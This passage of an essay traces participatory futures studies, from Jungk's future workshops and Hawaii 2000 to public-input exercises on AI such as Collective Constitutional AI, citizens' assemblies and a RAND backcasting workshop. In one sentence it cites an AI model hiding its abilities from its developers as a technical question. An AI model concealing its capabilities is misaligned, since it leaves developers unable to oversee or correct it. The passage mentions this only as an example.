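World3 and the AI models both contain quantities that speed up their own growth until something slows it. In the AI models, the documented source of this feature is economics rather than Forrester's work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes its equation from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones about how research drives economic growth, and Davidson and Houlden use the same kind of growth model. Equations for self-reinforcing growth are also much older than either field. Biologists used them for populations and bankers for compound interest, so their presence in both World3 and the AI models is weak evidence that the AI forecasters learned them from Forrester.

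The economist William Nordhaus was a critic in both debates. In 1973 he argued that Forrester's world model had too little data behind it. Decades later he devised tests of whether computing was about to cause runaway economic growth, and found that most of the evidence was against this happening soon. His work does not show that the people who built the AI models took anything from World3.

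## How the participatory movement worked

The European futurists and their American allies tried to get people to choose a future rather than predict one. Robert Jungk ran workshops where people planned the future of their street or hospital. Peace activists imagined a disarmed world and worked out how it might have come about. American states asked thousands of residents what they wanted by the end of the century. Brier scores measure the accuracy of forecasts, so nobody can use them to judge the results of these projects.

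### Why defining the future gives people power

Jungk and Johan Galtung argued for opening up futures research in the volume of papers from the Oslo conference. They feared that governments, armed forces and companies, which already paid for most of the research, would monopolize it. Andersson quotes their warning that "he who has insight into the future also controls some of the present".

Some of this power comes from knowing more. A developer who learns where a motorway will go can buy the land before anyone else. But a forecaster can also gain power without being especially accurate, by changing what other people think is possible. Jungk and Galtung gave the example of economic development, where most poor countries seemed to accept that their future was to catch up with where rich countries already were. A government that believes this will plan steelworks and motorways because rich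 countries have them, and may never consider anything else.

Hazel Henderson, an independent economist, told a futurists' convention in Washington in 1975 that professionals were essential, but that they had to recognise where their technical competence ended and their values counted for no more than anyone else's. This was her answer to the objection that letting more people discuss a forecast does not make it more accurate, and that an engineer knows more than most citizens about whether a reactor will work. Her division of labour is sensible but hard to apply, since choosing which futures to study takes both technical knowledge and values.

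Ossip Flechtheim thought that comparing likely futures with desirable ones would expose irrational goals. For example, a forecaster can extend the trend in weapons spending and report that both sides will have more missiles in ten years. If the forecaster also asks what the missiles are for, they may find that neither side will be safer.

Fred Polak's claim that hopeful images pull a society forward is harder to establish. Societies that are doing well have more reason to be hopeful, so hope may be a result of success as much as a cause. The workshop designers needed only the weaker claim that people seldom work towards a future they have never thought of.

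### A future workshop from start to finish

Jungk developed the future workshop in the 1960s and later wrote a handbook on it with Norbert Müllert. If a council planned to widen a road through a neighbourhood, for example, a workshop on the plan would go roughly as follows.

1. **Preparation.** The organisers agree on a question, invite the people affected and explain the rules. Twenty residents come.
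2. **Criticism.** The residents say what they dislike about the present situation, in short statements that a moderator writes on large sheets of paper. Nobody has to defend a complaint or offer a solution. The group sorts the complaints and votes on which matter most, and the winner is that children can't cross the road safely.
3. **Fantasy.** The residents turn the main complaints into their opposites and imagine a neighbourhood where these are true, as if money, law and political power were no obstacle. Nobody may call an idea impossible. Someone suggests replacing the road with a river.
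4. **Implementation.** The group brings the obstacles back and looks for something in the fantasies that it could achieve. The river becomes a proposal to close the road to cars on Sundays, and two residents agree to take it to the council.

A guide from Aalborg University in Denmark recommends a written record that names the people responsible for following up. *Future workshop* (von Meyer-Höfer and Elsasser, 2022) treats follow-up as a separate phase and reports that such projects usually last a few months and occasionally become permanent. Many organisations that commission workshops do not have that much time.

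The order of the phases addresses a common problem in meetings, where someone who knows the budget can dismiss an idea before others have finished describing it. Dalkey had made Delphi anonymous to keep dominant people from swaying the group, while Jungk kept everyone in the same room and banned objections for part of the day. The organisers still have a good deal of influence, as they do in a Delphi, because they choose the question and help to sort the answers.

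One recent workshop shows how far the method can move from its origins. *Evaluation of a University Project Using the Future Workshop Method* (Krzewińska and Dzimińska, 2025) describes a workshop about a pilot project at the University of Łódź in Poland. The participants held the criticism phase in June 2023 and the other two phases that December, in sessions of about four and a half hours. The gap gave them time to get more experience with the project and notice what needed improving. They discussed how the partners worked together and how to make the project a permanent part of the university's structure.

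All 14 participants belonged to the project team. Krzewińska and Dzimińska chose them over a random selection of the people affected because the discussion required detailed knowledge of the project. That is a good reason, but RAND used experts for the same reason. The three phases may help a staff team review its own work better than an ordinary meeting would, but they do not give outsiders a say.

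Jungk's workshops had more influence on the design of computer systems in Scandinavia, where researchers wanted employees to help shape the technology they would have to use. The Danish computer scientists Finn Kensing and Kim Halskov Madsen, for example, used the method with librarians.

Detailed records of the results of Jungk's own workshops in the 1970s are hard to find, and much of the evidence for the method comes from people who run it. Bayer's *Transformative learning through Robert Jungk's "Future Workshop"* draws on the experience of several moderators, who say that the method helps participants see a problem differently and plan further projects together. Bayer works at a library named after Jungk. The moderators saw the workshops firsthand, but they had usually left by the time a council decided on the participants' proposals.

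### Imagining a world without weapons

Elise Boulding, an American sociologist and peace activist, translated Polak's book on images of the future into English. In the 1960s she asked a group of disarmament specialists how a disarmed world would work, and found that they had no idea. If Polak was right, the peace movement had a serious weakness, because its members could not describe the world they were campaigning for.

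In the early 1980s she and Warren Ziegler, an educator who had been teaching groups to invent futures, ran workshops on imagining a world without weapons. A workshop usually took two or three days. Participants first wrote down what they hoped the world would have achieved in thirty years, a period long enough for large changes but short enough for many of them to live through. They practised imagining by recalling a childhood memory in as much detail as they could. Then they pictured themselves stepping through a hedge or a wall into the disarmed world, looked around, and told each other what they had seen.

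Small groups then worked out what institutions such a world would need, such as a way to settle border disputes without armies. Still speaking from the future, they "remembered" its history backwards. If the last weapons had gone by 2010, they asked what had happened in 2005 to make that possible, and then what had happened in 2000. When they reached the present, they planned what they would do themselves.

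This is backcasting in the usual sense. It is almost the reverse of Herman Kahn's scenarios, which started from the present. Kahn's method is better at showing where a policy might lead, but a writer who allows only plausible next steps may never reach a world very different from today's. Backcasting guarantees that participants reach that world, but they may invent whatever history it requires, such as every defence ministry suddenly changing its position.

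According to Boulding, groups tended to imagine similar worlds, with small communities, little hierarchy, and children taking part in adult life. This might be because people share deep hopes, or because those who chose to spend a weekend imagining disarmament already had much in common.

The organisers had also decided in advance that the imagined future would have no weapons, which was the main question in dispute. A participant who thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace could not choose a future that included them. Boulding and Ziegler could fairly reply that governments had planned for an armed world for decades, and that a disarmed one deserved a weekend's thought. Their workshops developed one option but could not show that the public preferred it.

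### Hawaii 2000

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that change was coming too fast for people and governments to cope with. He recommended "anticipatory democracy," which he later defined as "combining citizen participation with future consciousness." The best-known American experiments with it took place in Hawaii and Washington State.

Hawaii 2000 began because George Chaplin, a newspaper editor, needed a subject for a speech to the Hawaii Economic Association in late 1967. Burlingame (1999) recounts in *Back To The Future* that Chaplin found one in an article from Daniel Bell's Commission on the Year 2000. The project therefore has a documented link to the commission, whose experts included Kahn.

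Governor John Burns authorised the project on 30 June 1969 and Chaplin chaired it. Ten task forces spent the next year studying the state's future. They covered the economy, housing, the natural environment, political decision-making, the arts and "the quality of personal life," according to the contents list that accompanies *Hawaii (the Big Island) 2000*, a chapter in the project's book. Another paper in the book is titled "Can the Poor People Get a Robot, or just the Rich People?" Three of the smaller communities outside Oahu wrote their own reports. High-school students ran workshops, and a final conference met in August 1970.

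More than 2,000 residents took part, about one in 385 of the state's population of 770,000, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Missed opportunities* (2009). Jim Dator, a political scientist who had joined the University of Hawaii in 1969 partly to help with the project, wrote in *Orienting Hawaii to the Future* (1972) that it was meant to help citizens gain control over their personal and collective futures.

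The project had some effect on law. Hawaii Legislature's *Act 96* (1970) set up a state Commission on the Year 2000 with nine unpaid members and $50,000 in funding. The governor signed the act on 16 June 1970, two months before the conference met, although later accounts tend to treat the commission as a result of the conference. The year of preparation for the conference may well have persuaded the legislators. Hawaii State Archives' *Commission on the Year 2000* records that the first commissioners took office in March 1971, with Chaplin again as chair. The legislature also founded the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies that year, and it became one of the field's main teaching centres.

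The project's influence on planning is less clear. Hawaii Legislature's *Act 317* (1988) credits the commission with encouraging public discussion and helping to describe the "preferred futures" behind the state's general plan. State of Hawaii's *The Hawaii State Plan* (1978) mentions active participation by hundreds of citizens over three years. But Lowry and Kim write in *Anticipating Alternative Futures* (2003) that the effect of futures studies on ordinary public planning in Hawaii "has not been dramatic." State and county plans rarely extended more than ten years ahead, and officials told them that the future was unknowable and that they had enough trouble with the present. The accounts are compatible if the commission helped write the plan's goals without changing how planners worked.

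The commission closed in June 1981, more than eighteen years before 2000. The legislature removed it from the statute book in 1988.

Several predictions in the project's final report were wrong. It predicted that technology would free nearly everyone from work most of the time and that everyone would receive a guaranteed annual income. It also described free public transport and electric vehicles running on renewable energy, but in 2009 most people in Hawaii still commuted by petrol car and the state depended on imported fossil fuels. The participants did foresee the importance of electronics and biology.

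Dator thought inaction was a bigger problem than the wrong predictions. He told the Star-Bulletin that by the 1970s the people of Hawaii had known what needed fixing in energy, the environment and the economy, but had relied on mass tourism instead of developing the technologies they had correctly identified. Ten years before he spoke to the Star-Bulletin, he had told Burlingame that the sessions were still the best any community had held, but that they could also count as a failure because the 1973 oil crisis ended innovation in local government.

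### Alternatives for Washington

Governor Dan Evans started Alternatives for Washington in 1974, and it reached far more people. The main account of its results is by Clement Bezold, a political scientist. Toffler asked him to edit a book on such experiments, and he went on to promote them for a living. In *Anticipatory Democracy Revisited* (2006), Bezold reports that more than 60,000 people took part in focus groups, surveys or local meetings. John Osman of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, D.C., led the discussions.

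Participants developed eleven alternative futures for the state. Newspapers and broadcasters distributed explanations and questionnaires, and residents voted for the futures they preferred. The organisers turned the votes into a list of policies. Evans then asked the public the harder question of what the state should spend its money on, and tens of thousands of people answered.

The budget question made the programme unusual. Almost everyone wants better schools, cleaner rivers and lower taxes, so a vote on goals alone reveals little. Suppose residents rate schools 9 out of 10 and rivers 8. A governor with $10 million to spend can't tell from these ratings whether people would give up a new school to clean a river. If residents have to divide the $10 million themselves, their answers show how they would make that trade-off, which a budget office can use.

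About 60,000 of Washington's 3.5 million people (1.7%) took part, compared with 0.26% in Hawaii. But the Washington total includes both people who spent days in meetings and people who filled in a form from the newspaper, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

Evans had not involved the state's legislators, and they showed little interest when he sent them proposals based on the results. His successor, Dixy Lee Ray, more or less told her officials to ignore the programme. Even so, Bezold reports that about 80% of its recommendations were in place five years after it ended. He believes the programme had given citizens and pressure groups enough understanding to get the proposals through without the governor's help. Osman told him Evans had complained that the programme had left single-issue groups with opinions on the whole budget.

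The 80% figure would be remarkable, but the evidence for it is thin. In his 2006 paper, Bezold recalls that a state legislator asked the budget office for a count before speaking on a panel Bezold had organised. In *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures* (2010), he writes that "we" asked. Neither paper lists the recommendations or explains what counted as putting one in place. A recommendation to improve rural health care, for example, would be much easier to count as done than one to build a particular clinic.

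The programmes' costs are also hard to establish. David Baker, who reviewed fifteen American experiments for Bezold's book, advised organisers to find about $100,000 a year, which Bezold converts to $360,000 in 2005 dollars. By that standard, the $50,000 in Hawaii's 1970 act was small for a commission with a two-year mandate.

### Why the American programmes faded

Other American programmes were less open than these two. Jimmy Carter launched Goals for Georgia as governor, and Newt Gingrich, then a history professor, reviewed it for Bezold's book. Gingrich thought it had helped local leaders learn from each other and prepared people for Carter's reorganisation of the state government. But it had not explored alternative futures or systematically involved the public beyond those leaders. In Dallas, Robert Bradley found that a similar programme drew mainly on the better-off and failed to consider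 goals that directly concerned the city's poorest residents.

Toffler's national network did not last long either. *1976* (2009), a blog history of Washington's futurists, recounts that one group wrote a pretend annual report from 1980, in which futurism had become more participatory and more rigorous.

Bezold says the main weakness was dependence on one politician. A governor who starts a futures programme gets the credit, so the next governor has little reason to continue it. This may be a general problem with long-term planning in a democracy, since elected leaders serve four-year terms and a programme that looks thirty years ahead needs the support of several leaders who disagree with each other.

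In 1974 a committee of the US House of Representatives recommended that every standing committee carry out futures research and forecasting on the subjects it dealt with. The House adopted the rule, and it was still in force when Bezold wrote in 2006, but he thought foresight in Congress had declined. State courts were more receptive. Bezold reports that more than thirty state court systems had run some kind of futures project since the 1990s, most of them using training or materials from a team he led, which included people from the Hawaiian research centre. Judges and court administrators found the methods useful, but the public was no longer the main participant.

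### A congress in Ceaușescu's Romania

The movement's international organisation began in Romania, where the public had very little choice about the future. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government sponsored the 1972 congress in Bucharest, and his education minister, Mircea Malița, presided. Pavel Apostol, the philosopher who handled the drafting of the Federation's charter, had been a political prisoner under an earlier Romanian government. Andersson writes that the government was proud of its guests and kept them under surveillance. Jim Dator and Eleonora Masini, both later presidents of the Federation, remembered the atmosphere as frightening.

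The programme included sessions on public participation and "the creativity of the common Man," and Jungk ran one of his future workshops, which start with people saying what is wrong with the present. Romanians who spoke freely took a much greater risk than foreign visitors, who could fly home. Nearly all the East European delegates had official approval. Radovan Richta's group from Czechoslovakia, whose ideas about reforming communism had been prominent in Oslo, could not take part in such meetings after the Soviet invasion of 1968. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, the best-known Soviet futurist, was apparently threatened with prison when he got home.

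Dator and Masini are also the sources for the party representative's objection to the plural "Futures". They described it to Andersson in interviews almost forty years later. Apostol's handwritten 1974 account of the disputes over founding the Federation does not mention it, but a Romanian official might have had good reasons to leave it out.

Sources disagree about whether the Federation's name used the plural "Futures" before 1990. Farsight reports that the Federation dropped the "s" and restored it only that year, but the 1973 statutes, as Andersson quotes them, already name the "World Futures Studies Federation." The statutes are better evidence for the official name, though members may have used the singular in practice.

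The decision to meet there was debatable. The movement had criticised RAND for depending on the US military, yet it accepted a dictator's hospitality and gave him some prestige in return. Its defenders could point out that a congress in Paris or New York would have excluded most East Europeans, and that contact across the Iron Curtain was one of the movement's main purposes. Bestuzhev-Lada stayed in the Federation until the 1990s, which suggests that he found some value in the contact. But the people with the most original ideas about the future of communism could not come.

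Like communist governments, the Japanese Futurological Society wanted to control the Federation's membership. Andersson found that the society, which was closely involved in planning Japan's economic growth, tried to keep independent Japanese thinkers out.

### Who was missing

Jungk and Galtung had objected that rich countries were defining everyone's future, and the same objection soon applied to their own movement. The conference committee turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania in 1973 because its members did not believe an African country could organise the event. They had just held, or were about to hold, a conference in Bucharest watched by the secret police. A conference planned for India fell through at a late stage for political reasons that remain unclear.

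Toffler's 1972 collection *The Futurists* presented 23 leading figures from both sides of the field, including Jungk, Polak, Flechtheim, Helmer and Kahn. Margaret Mead was the only woman. One of the futurists was Indian, one was Japanese, and none were from Africa or Latin America.

In the 1990s the feminist scholar Ivana Milojević argued that this affected what futurists studied as well as who they were. Many futurists expected dramatic changes in weapons, computers and space travel but assumed that women would go on doing the same work in the same kind of family. Their work hardly mentioned the care of children and old people, which takes up a large part of most people's lives. A Delphi panellist can answer "never" to a question about Moon bases, but can't give a view on childcare if the questionnaire doesn't ask about it.

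In 1993 Ziauddin Sardar, a British-Pakistani writer, accused futures studies of "colonising" the future, because its standard books and methods came from the West and treated other civilisations as problems for Western experts to manage. He argued that inviting more Africans and Asians to conferences would not be enough if Western authors had already decided the main features of the future they were there to discuss. Guillermina Baena Paz, a Mexican political scientist, later described an approach emerging in Latin America whose followers wanted a future that was not "colonized". Their slogan was "Prospective with everybody for the welfare of everyone."

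Her remarks appear in Jones and Baena Paz (2008), a collection of members' professional life stories that she helped to compile for *Futures*. The 24 contributors represented sixteen countries, of which none was in Africa and only one, Mexico, was in Latin America. The contributors volunteered, so the collection is not a census of the Federation, but it suggests that the problem remained after 35 years.

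The movement's defenders can reasonably reply that the Federation held conferences in Cairo in 1978, Mexico City in 1981 and Beijing in 1988, and that UNESCO paid for some participants from poorer countries to travel. Masini, a feminist and sociologist, worked to turn the Federation's attention towards development and peace. Several of the critics also worked in the field, and Sardar later edited *Futures*, one of its leading journals. Publishing its critics gave the movement a better chance of improving than ignoring them would have, although Sardar might have answered that the discipline was still Western even if its own journal published criticism of it.

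Inviting everyone to take part can also produce visions that the organizers don't want, a problem the early futurists seldom faced. Jungk and Galtung mostly assumed that if ordinary people could choose, they would choose peace and equality. Farsight raises this problem about the European Union, which now asks citizens for their visions of Europe's future. If many come to want less integration, or none, the EU's futurists will have to decide whether to promote the official vision or report the popular one.

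### Why the results are hard to score

A forecast of the world's population in 1984 can be compared with the actual figure to measure its error. Hawaii's residents said in 1970 that they wanted free public transport. They may have been wrong to want it, but the state's failure to provide it doesn't settle that. Reports like theirs also mix predictions with wishes. For example, "Everyone will receive a guaranteed annual income" is phrased as a prediction but was probably meant as a hope.

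Even a recommendation that a government carries out may not count as a success for the programme, because the government might have done the same thing anyway. The effect of a programme is

recommendations adopted with the programme − recommendations that would have been adopted without it

Bezold reports that the state adopted 80% of the recommendations from Alternatives for Washington. Suppose there were 100 recommendations, of which the state adopted 80. If the legislature would have adopted 75 of those anyway, the programme added 5. If it would have adopted 30, the programme added 50. The number adopted is on record, at least in principle, but nobody observed how many the legislature would have adopted without the programme. That number might be large, since people who take part in such programmes tend to recommend things that are already popular, and popular proposals often become law.

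Bezold acknowledges that organisers seldom plan an evaluation from the start, and that nobody has systematically compared the long-term effects of most of these programmes. Some of this was avoidable. A state could have published a dated list of specific recommendations, as Gordon and Helmer did with their forecasts, and compared its later laws with those of similar states. Or it could have held workshops in half of its counties, chosen at random, and checked ten years later whether their budgets differed from those of the other counties. Both tests would have been imperfect, but more informative than asking the budget office for a tally.

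Supporters can reply that participation is worth having whatever it achieves, because people have a right to a say in decisions that will shape their lives, just as they have a right to vote even if their candidate loses. Gingrich and others also valued what participants learned from each other, which would not show up in a count of new laws. This is a good argument, but if the point is to give people a say, organisers should be able to show who had one, which is much easier to measure than an effect on history. By that standard, Washington's programme did fairly well on numbers and Dallas did poorly on who was included. The Federation had not yet given "all people" much of a say, since it declined to meet in Tanzania.

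## Public participation in decisions about AI

Jungk and Galtung's complaint that a small group was defining everyone's future has a recent counterpart from within the field of existential risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field relied on values few people share, and that the public should help decide which risks are worth taking. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

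Since then, several organisers have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave and how governments should use AI, and RAND has tried a participatory method from futures studies. Most of the organisers took their methods from deliberative democracy, the theory that citizens make better and fairer decisions when they discuss a question first.

### Whose values define the risk

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, so adding happy people to the universe counts as an improvement. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

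These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", so a humanity that lived peacefully and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would fall into the same category as one that went extinct in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of transhumanists in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measures what the public thinks about extinction. Cremer and Kemp ask for more research on that, and they concede that an unpopular view may still be true.

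The values also affect the advice. Suppose that building advanced AI carries a 10% risk of extinction. (The numbers here are invented.) Let the world without it be worth 1, extinction 0, and the world with it *W*. Building it has the higher expected value if

0.9 × *W* > 1

which means that *W* must be more than about 1.11. Someone who expects AI to make the world 5% better should refuse, since 0.9 × 1.05 is only 0.945. Someone who looks forward to trillions of happy digital people might put *W* at 1,000 and should accept. They agree about every probability and disagree about what to do.

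But the second person also has a strong reason to wait. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to them, or ten times the value of the whole world without AI. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003, concluding that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed. Techno-utopian values therefore do not necessarily favour building AI quickly, but they do rule out never building it. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field seldom takes the option of never building AI seriously. They criticise the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI the largest existential risk of the next century, for recommending research on safe AGI rather than delays, bans or citizen surveys.

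Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to humanity's potential before they know what that potential is. They make an exception for extinction, because they accept that most people would want to avoid it. This exception is large, since many researchers who worry about AI are worried specifically about extinction and do not need Bostrom's broader definition of existential risk.

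They propose separating the scientific study of extinction from the debate about which futures are good, recruiting researchers with more varied beliefs, and putting policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies. A wider group of citizens would then have to approve the recommendations, since those citizens would bear the risk.

### The case for leaving it to experts

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that many of the questions are technical, and that a citizens' panel cannot settle by vote whether an AI model is hiding its abilities from its developers. Cremer and Kemp answer that diverse groups often solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals, and cite a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In that model, everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better and differs only in how they search. People who disagree about existential risk often disagree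 about which outcomes would be better. The model therefore provides a good reason to want more variety in a research team, but little guidance on how to choose between values.

The public can also be mistaken. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows that a majority's accuracy depends heavily on how likely each voter is to be right. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voters who have all watched the same film about killer robots are not independent, and they may share an error, just as RAND's bomb experts could.

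Cremer and Kemp point out that the public is usually criticized for being too cautious, for example about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A cautious public is less likely to approve a reckless project, but caution can also do harm. If fear of nuclear power kept coal-fired power stations open, people died from the smoke.

The objection that there is too little time is harder to answer. If Kokotajlo's forecasts are right, AI could automate coding before anyone could set up a world assembly. But a short deadline also makes an irreversible decision more likely, which is a reason to get people's consent first. Cremer and Kemp add that governments often use emergencies to take powers they do not give back, and that the threat of sudden nuclear war left the American president able to order a nuclear attack alone. As a compromise, citizens could settle general rules in advance, such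 as what evidence should trigger a pause, and officials could apply them quickly.

### Writing rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked some 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The organisers sought a sample that roughly matched American adults in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

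Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and correct its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers turned the public's 275 statements into such a constitution. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, estimates how much of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies these estimates to give the statement a score. Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to be included.

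Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and another has 20%. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74 and is included. If 98% of the large group and 50% of the small one agree with another statement, it scores 0.49 and is excluded, although 88% of all participants support it. The scoring therefore protects minorities, at least those large enough to form a group, more than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests when it objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. In practice there was little disagreement, and the typical statement was about as divisive as one with 85% for and 10% against.

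The researchers merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the public's statements and the other written by Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities.

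The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It answered that the Moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer, but it more often declined to give political opinions. Human raters found a small difference in how harmful the models were, but *Collective Constitutional AI* labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model was safer. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

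Participants voted on each principle separately and never had to say which should take priority when two conflicted. The budget question in Alternatives for Washington was meant to solve this problem. Similar trade-offs arise when a chatbot must be both honest and kind, and here they were left to the model.

In 2024 Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the company relied on a different set of people for the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic's staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outsiders included experts in law, psychology and philosophy.

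OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants, who had to be able to read English, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their rankings without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared its rankings with theirs.

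People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Researchers and a language model drafted changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

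The reviewers had a fair reason not to adopt everything. Someone who likes a single persuasive political message has not considered the effect of a chatbot writing millions of them, each aimed at a different voter. But the organisers could have explained this to the participants and asked them again, as Delphi's organisers did. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in the method.

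### Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly involves fewer people but gives them much more time. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held one for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how the organisers chose the members. They wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 (2.5% of the original list) were willing and able to attend. The organisers then drew 40 names by a weighted lottery that brought the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

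The weighting worked fairly well for the characteristics it covered. People with university-level education made up 49% of the volunteers but 38% of the assembly. The weighting could not correct for volunteers being interested enough in AI to give up two weekends.

Members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and politicians and choosing issues. During the second they wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for secure funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples. The main introductory speaker was a professor from EPFL's AI Center. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they left with a more favourable view of AI than when they arrived. The result would have been more convincing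 if the organiser had less to gain, though none of this shows that anyone misled the members.

Other assemblies have dealt with narrower questions. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports on a jury convened by a platform of patients' groups, scientists and industry. The Belgian Federal Government held a panel during its 2024 EU presidency. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington.

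| Assembly | Members | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | Citizens drawn by lot, who met for three weekends | AI and the EU | A report to the government |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 people chosen to represent the population, who met from September to December | AI in health care | A call for strong legislation |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people, weighted lottery, four days | AI in general | 20 proposals |
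| Snohomish County | 40 people drawn by lot, three weekends | The county government's own use of AI | 35 recommendations out of more than 50 proposed |

All four could only make recommendations, and there is no good evidence yet that any of them changed a law. Snohomish County's assembly probably has the best chance of doing so, because the county asked the question and can act on the answer on its own.

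Many participants in Alternatives for Washington only filled in a form. The 40 in Snohomish spent a combined total of more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. The trade-off for this depth is a very small sample. If half of the population holds some view, the share in a random group of 40 will usually fall between 34% and 66%. A close vote in such an assembly could easily go the other way with different members, so the assembly's reasons deserve more attention than its vote counts.

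Other bodies are still asking for a citizens' assembly. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI, and its vice-chair urged the government to set it up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day meeting of 99 stakeholders led to a similar recommendation for Scotland and the UK. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance to include local assemblies and global citizen deliberation. It published a white paper in July 2026 and later made recommendations for the next dialogue.

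### A hopeful future at RAND

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to current decisions, held a backcasting workshop on AI in Washington, D.C. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes the workshop as a pilot. The organizers deliberately left out existential risk and asked how AI might lead to a good future.

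The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most had an earlier connection with RAND or the institute. They worked in two groups, each with a different description of 2045.

In "Rising Choir", a program called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and helps them govern themselves directly. There are two humanoid robots for every person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. "The Singularis" describes a "post-human civilization" in which people with and without AI implants live in harmony and work ten hours a week.

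In the morning, each group imagined it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had, to everyone's surprise, made the world flourish. The groups had an hour to work out the plot, then a journalist who covers AI interviewed their spokespeople as if they had written the books. Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that came with technologies such as electricity, and the rise of monopolies. The groups then revised their stories.

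Participants spent much of the morning doubting the scenarios. This was reasonable, since a twentyfold increase between 2024 and 2045 means growth of about 15% every year. The group discussing "The Singularis" found a plausible first step, in which patients with chronic diseases ask for AI implants as treatment and doctors gradually begin to offer them to healthy people. After lunch, the discussions broadened. One group considered whether institutions built for the twentieth century could survive, and the other considered how a government with few AI experts could regulate companies that employed most of them. The participants ended with competition law, public investment in research, and international cooperation.

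Lempert and colleagues think the history helped participants look beyond current policy. It may have, but the groups had also had several hours by the afternoon to get used to a strange task and run out of objections. The organisers did no formal evaluation, but they suggest comparing future workshops with and without the historical cases, which would properly test whether the history helps. Their account also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that useful AI can be cheap. DeepSeek became famous for this in January 2025, seven months after the workshop, so the account probably includes some later thinking.

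The workshop took its method from the participatory futures movement, but its organisers chose the futures. Boulding's participants had imagined most of their disarmed world themselves, whereas RAND gave its participants two futures written in advance. The outside group Existential Hope had produced the first in a competition for people early in their AI careers, and RAND's staff had written the second, which is close to the transhumanist vision that Cremer and Kemp consider unrepresentative. The organisers recognised part of the problem and recommended that participants write their own scenarios next time and that organisers invite a wider range of people, including "everyday citizens".

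The workshop was a pilot, so it was not tied to any decision, and there is no sign that it changed one. It does show that RAND's staff were willing to start from a desirable future, which the European futurists had accused their predecessors at RAND of neglecting.

### Where the organisers found their methods

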